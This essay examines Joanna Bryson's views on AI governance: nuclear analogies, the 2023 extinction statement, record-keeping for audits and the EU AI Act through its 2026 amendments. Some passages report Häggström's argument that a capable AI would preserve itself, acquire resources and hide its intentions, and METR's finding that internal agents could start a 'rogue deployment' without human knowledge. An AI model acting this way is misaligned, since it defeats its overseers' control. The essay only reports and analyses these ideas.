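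In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson call for a central agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology. They admire the IAEA for combining technical expertise with political independence. In 2003 its director general contradicted the United States by telling the UN Security Council that its inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson also want governments to start soon. The IAEA had more than a decade to build expertise before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and gave it much more to do.

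Governments could create a new agency or strengthen the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 countries for which Bryson had served as an expert. She had found the experience frustrating. The Trump administration had insisted that the Partnership should not develop "high-level AI norms or policy", and the Partnership's steering committee took this to mean that the experts could not study governance at all. But American resistance need not last. The Reagan administration rejected an international climate panel in 1985 but helped found one in 1988.

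Critics of the comparison argue that AI spreads more easily than nuclear material, and that how it would lead to disaster is less clear. Backovsky and Bryson reply that computation is physical, since it needs chips, buildings and energy, and that the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips much as it restricts some nuclear equipment. This answer works well for the data centres that train the largest models, but less well for a finished model, which a thief can copy without moving any hardware.

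People often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Bryson uses the comparison with nuclear power for a narrower purpose. In *On Global AI Governance*, Bryson (2023) explains that AI resembles nuclear power more than the climate because regulation shapes the effects of any technology far more than it shapes nature. In the same post, she opposes a single set of laws for the whole world. In April 2026, in notes for a UN dialogue, Bryson (2026) warned that the UN should never become "a weaponisable centralised enforcer". An agency that only inspected and advised,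 and left enforcement to states, might satisfy her, but she does not ask for one in the notes.

### The extinction statement and the charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

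Bryson responded on Twitter the next day with a post that begins "The letter was published to coincide with". *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a news report from the German broadcaster DW, has a sentence that starts with the same words and goes on to mention a meeting in Sweden where American and European politicians were expected to discuss regulating AI. Bryson was probably quoting DW to draw attention to the timing.

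She was more explicit in her Carnegie Council interview that September, saying that some people really do fear AI (she had heard Elon Musk was one of them) but that others "are or were just trying to distract regulators". She suspected that companies had timed the release of generative AI to confuse the European Union while it was finishing its AI Act, though she added, "Maybe I am being overly paranoid".

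In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström cites Bryson's tweet as an example of "conspiracy theories" about why people raise the alarm. The label is harsh for a suspicion she held so tentatively, and she had some grounds for it. DW reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act before backing down. But the date of a press release is thin evidence of a motive, her suspicion explains little about why academics like Bengio signed, and a company's warning can be true even if it is self-interested.

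Häggström also describes two early studies of whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. Grunewald compared several measures of the attention and resources that AI ethics received before and after the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 and two open letters put existential risk in the news. Attention and resources increased substantially during the rest of the year, but so much else was happening in AI that the cause of the increase is unknown. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first been exposed to concerns about AI safety showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics.

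Häggström does not regard these results as conclusive, but they count against the general claim that one concern takes money and attention from the other. They do not test Bryson's suspicion about regulators, since a government could weaken a law because of alarming stories even while AI ethics was getting more money and press coverage. However, the final AI Act put extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, so the alarm may have led to more regulation.

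### Häggström's case for existential risk

Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the argument for it. He sets the argument out in three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine that is vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking it would need to take over the world.
2. People can do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

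He argues that such a machine is possible because evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, which is very unlikely to have found the best possible design. He also relies on two ideas about goals from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The first is that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a brilliant machine might aim only to make paperclips. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent machine, whatever its goal, would have reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. It would not need a robot body, because it could persuade or deceive people into doing things for it.

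Bryson and Kime argue in *Just an Artifact* that a machine has no desire for power unless someone puts it there. Häggström's point that power is useful for almost any goal answers this argument. Deep Blue had no option to acquire more power because it could choose only between chess moves, but an AI agent that can write code, send messages and rent computers does have that option.

Häggström accepts that he has not proved the premise about goals. His argument shows how a capable machine could become dangerous without anyone intending it, but not how likely this is.

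### Does responsibility answer the fear of losing control?

People can be responsible for AI and still lose control of it. If a laboratory lets a dangerous virus escape, its responsibility does not stop the epidemic. Bryson's kind of accountability works by deterring people and helping them learn from mistakes, and she and Backovsky deny that learning after a mistake is "a poor outcome". After human extinction, nobody would be left to be punished or to learn, so responsibility can help only beforehand, by obliging makers not to build or release a system they cannot control.

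Bryson has come closer to discussing such systems than her remark about "nonsense" suggests. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response to a UN report, Bryson (2024) argues that AI "is not unitary, and it does not act", because it is a set of software techniques and services, and that asking what AI will do is therefore meaningless. This is a fair objection to loose talk about "AI", but a takeover would need only one particular system, or many copies of it. In the same response, she proposes that the report should say that a rogue AI system temporarily escaping control "cannot be entirely ruled out". She compares this to "flash crashes", in which automated trading sends prices plunging within minutes, and notes that people have quickly resolved such problems so far.

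The word "temporarily" matters here because a trading program does not resist when the exchange suspends trading, whereas Häggström's argument is about systems that would have a reason to resist. Bryson's position also requires such systems to remain under control. In her 2026 notes she says that AI "must express the intentions of those operating the AI", because otherwise nobody can hold the operators to account, and she calls this the only real way to achieve ethical "alignment". Häggström argues that nobody has a convincing plan for ensuring that very capable systems do what people intend. In a chapter for a NATO series, Bryson argues that meaningful human oversight is both possible and necessary. Häggström would agree that it is necessary, but his argument raises doubt about whether it is possible for very capable systems.

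METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Such a deployment is far from conquering the world, but Bryson's position requires companies to prevent this kind of failure.

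Häggström thinks the ability to do AI research is especially important, because development may become orders of magnitude faster once machines match humans at it. That would undermine the reassurance in *Just an Artifact* that "There is no Singularity", the supposed point at which machines outgrow human control. Bryson and Kime reasoned that people would have a long period of gradual change in which to adapt. A faster pace would also leave less time for the audits and regulation Bryson relies on.

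Those audits can work as she hopes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument left out a way AI research could speed up substantially. The review was much like the outside checks of company records that Bryson recommends, although finding a gap in the evidence does not make a model controllable.

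## What Bryson says about regulating AI, from robot principles to the EU AI Act

Bryson's interest in outside checks goes back to 2010, when two British research councils, one for the arts and humanities and one for engineering and the physical sciences, held a meeting on robot ethics. She recalls it in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, a book that Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025) edited. Nobody had planned for the meeting to produce anything, but the academics needed something to justify the time. They wrote five Principles of Robotics, which came out in 2011:

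1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Makers should not design robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".
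5. It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

The first three principles rework Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which robots must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect themselves. The group gave these duties to makers, owners and operators instead. Bryson pressed for the fourth principle because she worried that people would mistake machines for persons. The lawyer Lilian Edwards proposed the fifth. Bryson thought it impractical, but says it was the first to become law, even in the United States.

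People from the military asked for the national security exception, pointing out that Britain sells weapons. Bryson at first saw it as a bad compromise. She now defends it, saying that a law nobody will apply is a bad law and that civilian rules differ from the rules of war. She argues that civilians and police may kill only to defend their own lives, and that a robot has no life to defend. This argument is incomplete, since police may also use lethal force to save somebody else, which a robot could do.

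Bryson traces two of the robot principles into the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. Under the OECD's version of the second, designers should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Its version of the fourth has softer language about exploitation, but adds that people should be able to challenge a system's outcomes. The resemblance is close, but so many companies and governments had published similar lists by 2019 that it is weak evidence of copying. Neither document was binding, and Bryson thinks such recommendations have failed. She cites the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent branch managers.

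### Governing AI through its records

Her 2019 guide for bureaucrats describes something a government could enforce. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, chair of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, was one of the officials who had asked for it. He met Bryson at a conference in December 2018. She has heard that he liked to tell people he was the smart bureaucrat in the title, and she says that much of the content influenced the group's final document. The extent of that influence is hard to judge because the group had 52 members. In its April 2019 guidelines, the group did ask for AI that people can trace and audit, as Smuha and Yeung report in *The European Union’s AI Act*.

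Bryson wants the makers and operators of AI to keep records of:

- every change to the code, with who made it, when and why
- the software libraries they used and where these came from
- the data they used for machine learning and where it came from
- how they trained the system, and who did what
- the settings they chose for training, and who changed them
- how they chose and ran their tests, before release and during operation, and what the tests found
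- what the running system perceives, what it does and why

The records have to be secure, or nobody could trust them. Records from a running system contain personal information about users and bystanders, so Bryson wants operators to delete them as soon as they safely can. Together, the records show how people built a system and how it operates, so they correspond to the accounts in her comparison with a bank audit.

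Bryson's example of good practice is the car industry. She writes that after every fatal accident involving a self-driving car, the whole world knew within a week what the car had detected, how it had processed that information and why its makers had set it up that way. She credits this to the industry's long experience of regulation. In a later case, in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise had the recordings, but its first reports to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. Such records help only if someone outside the company has the power to demand them and the time to read them.

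### Scoring loan applicants

Loan-scoring software is a harder test because its failures are less visible than a crash. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who scores below 600, and a self-employed decorator scores 587. The records Bryson calls for would show that the bank trained the model on its own loans from the previous ten years and that testers compared the error rates for men and women. They would also show who chose the settings and what data the software had about the decorator. An auditor could then rerun the application through the same version of the model with one detail changed. If a different postcode raised the score to 610, the bank would have to explain why. The auditor could discover the effect of the postcode without interpreting the model's weights.

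But even complete records could miss the most important fault. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it has rarely lent to the self-employed, it has little evidence about them, and tests on past customers will not reveal how many good borrowers it turns away. An auditor might notice the gap, but only by asking about people who are not in the data.

Bryson's rule about deletion causes another difficulty. Investigators of a car crash know at once which recordings they need, whereas discrimination in lending may show up only over thousands of decisions. A bank that quickly deleted its records to protect privacy would also delete the evidence. The guide also does not give the decorator any right to see the records, and it does not settle whether a bank may use postcodes. Bryson expects other laws to do that. She later wrote that she does not care whether a decision system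 consists of "clockwork and hamsters", as long as someone who is refused a loan gets enough explanation to check that nobody violated their rights.

### Google's advisory council

Before any such law existed for AI, Bryson tried to influence a company directly. In late March 2019 Google named her to its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

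In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson explains that the council was due to meet a few weeks later to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. She had wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, laughter or how they move a pen on a tablet. As far as she could tell, Google had deliberately picked outspoken people who disagreed with one another but would listen. She concludes that everyone would be less safe without the council, especially the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked it.

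In a postscript from August 2024, Bryson notes that another member, the former diplomat William Burns, went on to run the CIA. She also quotes an account of how conservatives and Trump's allies criticised James's leadership of Heritage, before a successor took over and the foundation wrote Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump presidency. Bryson seems to imply that the protesters had targeted the wrong person.

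That does not answer the employees, who objected to what James had said about people like them. Bryson's claim about safety is also impossible to check. The council had no power over Google, which could have kept its policy whatever the council said. Her better point is that technology companies can't simply wait for the law when they already know about a danger. The EU eventually passed some law on face recognition.

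### Three European laws before the AI Act

In her January 2024 post on human experience and regulation, Bryson gives most of the credit to laws that came before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fully in force since 2018, sets rules for anyone who handles personal data. Bryson compares personal data to airspace, which nobody needed to defend until there were aeroplanes. AI makes data dangerous in a similar way, because whoever can search and combine it can predict and manipulate people. The GDPR requires companies to be open about how they use data and gives people the right to correct mistakes and to have "entirely automated" decisions reviewed. The decorator could request a review, provided no bank employee had a real say in the refusal.

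She also values the GDPR for showing that the EU could govern foreign companies. She writes that Google and Microsoft threatened to withdraw their services but preferred to keep access to 450 million fairly wealthy people.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers profiling, targeted advertising and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Bryson likes its method. The EU could never inspect everything a technology company does, so the DSA makes companies look for the risks in their own services and leaves officials to "check the work".

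The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the power of the largest platforms. Bryson argues that the United States invented antitrust law to stop companies becoming too powerful for a democracy to govern, then largely stopped enforcing it around 2000. She was sceptical of the DMA at first, because the EU already had a competition authority, but its flexibility won her over. Officials can increase the penalties for a company that keeps misbehaving, eventually breaking it up, or relax their supervision of one that shows it can be trusted.

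### Three achievements of the AI Act, and an omission

Bryson calls the AI Act "almost an afterthought" in the same post, and sometimes suspects that the EU designed it as a decoy to draw lobbyists away from the DSA and DMA. She credits it with three achievements:

1. It confirms that digital products are subject to product law, and requires makers of high-risk systems to keep the records that liability cases need.
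2. It bans uses of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights.
3. It requires all AI to be identifiable as AI.

Bryson's first claim is broadly right about high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring. But in the book Raue and colleagues edited, the Commission official Irina Orssich writes that the "vast majority" of AI systems have no additional obligations under the Act. For those systems, Bryson's claim depends more on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product. She says in her chapter that it made her very happy.

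Bryson says the bans mostly concern privacy, and gives a social credit score and a database of everyone's location as examples. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists social scoring among nine banned practices, but doesn't list a general ban on location databases. It also lists building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Some of the other bans have more to do with manipulation than privacy.

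Her third item overstates Article 50, which covers only particular situations and does not require a label on a spam filter, for example. Providers must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated content so that software can detect it, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Even so, Article 50 turns much of the British principle about machine nature into binding law.

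Bryson's list leaves out the duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models. All providers of these models must supply documentation. The 2024 Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the EU's code of practice, the risks they have to consider include a loss of human control.

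These duties are in tension with Bryson's view that talk of AI as an existential threat is nonsense, but they use methods she recommends. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the Commission's AI Office told companies at a July meeting that analysing how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release. Participants also discussed clauses that would let a company deploy a less safe model because its competitors had done so. The Office said companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Without such limits, careless competitors could lower the "state of the art" on which Bryson's 2019 standard relies.

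### Did Bryson change her mind?

In 2025 Bryson sounded much more enthusiastic. Introducing her chapter *From Definition to Regulation* (2025) on her website, she calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation". Yet the chapter repeats the suspicion about a decoy and describes the Act as "super boring. Beautifully boring". She finds it dull compared with the DSA and DMA because it applies familiar product rules to software, which is also why she thinks it is good. She compares a company that blames a faulty program on the libraries it used to a builder who blames a collapsed bridge on bad concrete.

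Her opinion of the Act's quality therefore barely changed, although her emphasis did. In the chapter she was defending the Act against critics who said Brussels had written it badly or illegitimately. She also discussed the general-purpose models she had left out in 2024. Worries about them "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023", she writes, probably with help from big companies that wanted to raise costs for smaller rivals. But the heaviest duties fall on the largest providers, and she thinks those providers deserve the cost.

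### What Haataja and Bryson wanted to improve

Bryson had tried to improve the Act while it was still a draft. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, she and Meeri Haataja, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, assessed the Parliament's amendments before the final negotiations (Haataja and Bryson, 2023). They welcomed a right for individuals and groups to complain to the authorities, and a right to a clear explanation of AI's part in a decision. They also supported documentation duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

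Haataja and Bryson opposed placing extra duties on AI for problems that also arise without it. The Parliament wanted every organisation that used a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights and consult the people affected. They replied that hiring changes lives whether or not software is involved, and that burdens on AI alone would encourage companies to pretend their software was not AI. This is a good argument for extending such checks to human decisions, but a weaker one for dropping them, since one scoring program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. The final Act kept a narrower version of the requirement, which still covers banks that score loan applicants.

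Haataja and Bryson were most alarmed by a proposal to let companies decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area posed no "significant risk". A company would have sent a one-page notice to the authorities, who would have had three months to object. The final Act still lets companies claim an exemption, but only on limited grounds and never for systems that profile individuals. Bryson's preference is less consistent than this objection suggests. In 2023 she and Haataja asked for a definite list of high-risk uses, but in the 2025 chapter she says the care a company takes should rise continuously with its own assessment of the risk. The two positions are compatible only if the list determines which companies have duties and the assessment determines how much they must do.

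### Critics of the Act

Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung object to the product law that Bryson admires. Smuha coordinated the expert group that Ala-Pietilä chaired, and Yeung was a member. They argue that the Act leaves many key tasks to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective ways for people to seek redress. The Commission had borrowed its approach from rules for goods such as toys and fertilisers, and its first proposal gave no rights to people subject to AI systems.

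The decorator's case supports them. Parents know something went wrong when a toy breaks and cuts their child, but someone refused a loan may never suspect the software. A system can also pass every check its maker designed and still treat a group unfairly. Bryson would answer that officials cannot supervise every company continuously and have to rely on records and inspections. She may be right, but that requires enough inspectors and people who know they have been harmed. The rights to complain and to an explanation, which she and Haataja supported, help with the second requirement.

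In *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), Roger Clarke, a consultant on information technology policy, judges the Act as a practical system of regulation and finds that every part of it fails against his 16 criteria. He admits that the weights and scores are subjective, so the verdict matters less than the particular faults he finds. For example, he argues that the Act defines an AI system so loosely that the definition would cover a program that calculated the value of a bakery's goods in 1951, even though the drafters meant to exclude simple software.

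Bryson would probably see that as a strength. She wants the duties to depend on what a system can do to people, whether it uses a large language model or a spreadsheet. When a Google employee told her that only machine learning less than a year old was high-risk, she replied that the riskiest AI so far had involved "liking kittens". People had been clicking "like" on Facebook for years before the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica exploited the data. Clarke's complaint about length is harder for her to dismiss, because the Act runs to about 90,000 words even though it supposedly just says that software is a product.

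Other critics, including Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the Act overregulates. One American think tank, according to Bryson, put the cost of compliance at about €2 million a year for each company, but Haataja calculated between €80,000 and €200,000.

### The Act in December 2026

The EU has since delayed much of the Act. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the following dates:

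| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure to users; enforcement begins |
| December 2026 | New bans from the amendment; marking of content from older generative systems |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

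The new bans took effect on 2 December. They cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The delay therefore affects the part Bryson values most, the records and due diligence for high-risk systems. It happened partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that show companies how to comply. They published the first of these standards in October 2026. The missed deadlines are awkward for Bryson's claim that product law stays up to date because each industry works out its own best practice. The AI industry may eventually do so, but the law had to be delayed in the meantime. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems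 breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time.

The amendment also removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly, and gave the Commission until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into a separate law. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. Without the record that Bryson's 2019 list would have required, the driver cannot show whether the sensors or the training data were to blame.

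Haataja and Bryson also expected a separate AI Liability Directive to ensure compensation for people harmed by AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, fills only part of the gap. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help the worker hit by the forklift but not the decorator who was refused a loan.

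When Bryson praised EU digital law in 2025, before the amendment, she added the condition "Provided that we defend it and enforce it". She was already worried that weak enforcement had been a big problem with the GDPR, and that the Commission had not searched widely enough for people to oversee the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that by July 2026 the EU was weakening the GDPR itself. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the AI Act too slowly and with too few resources.
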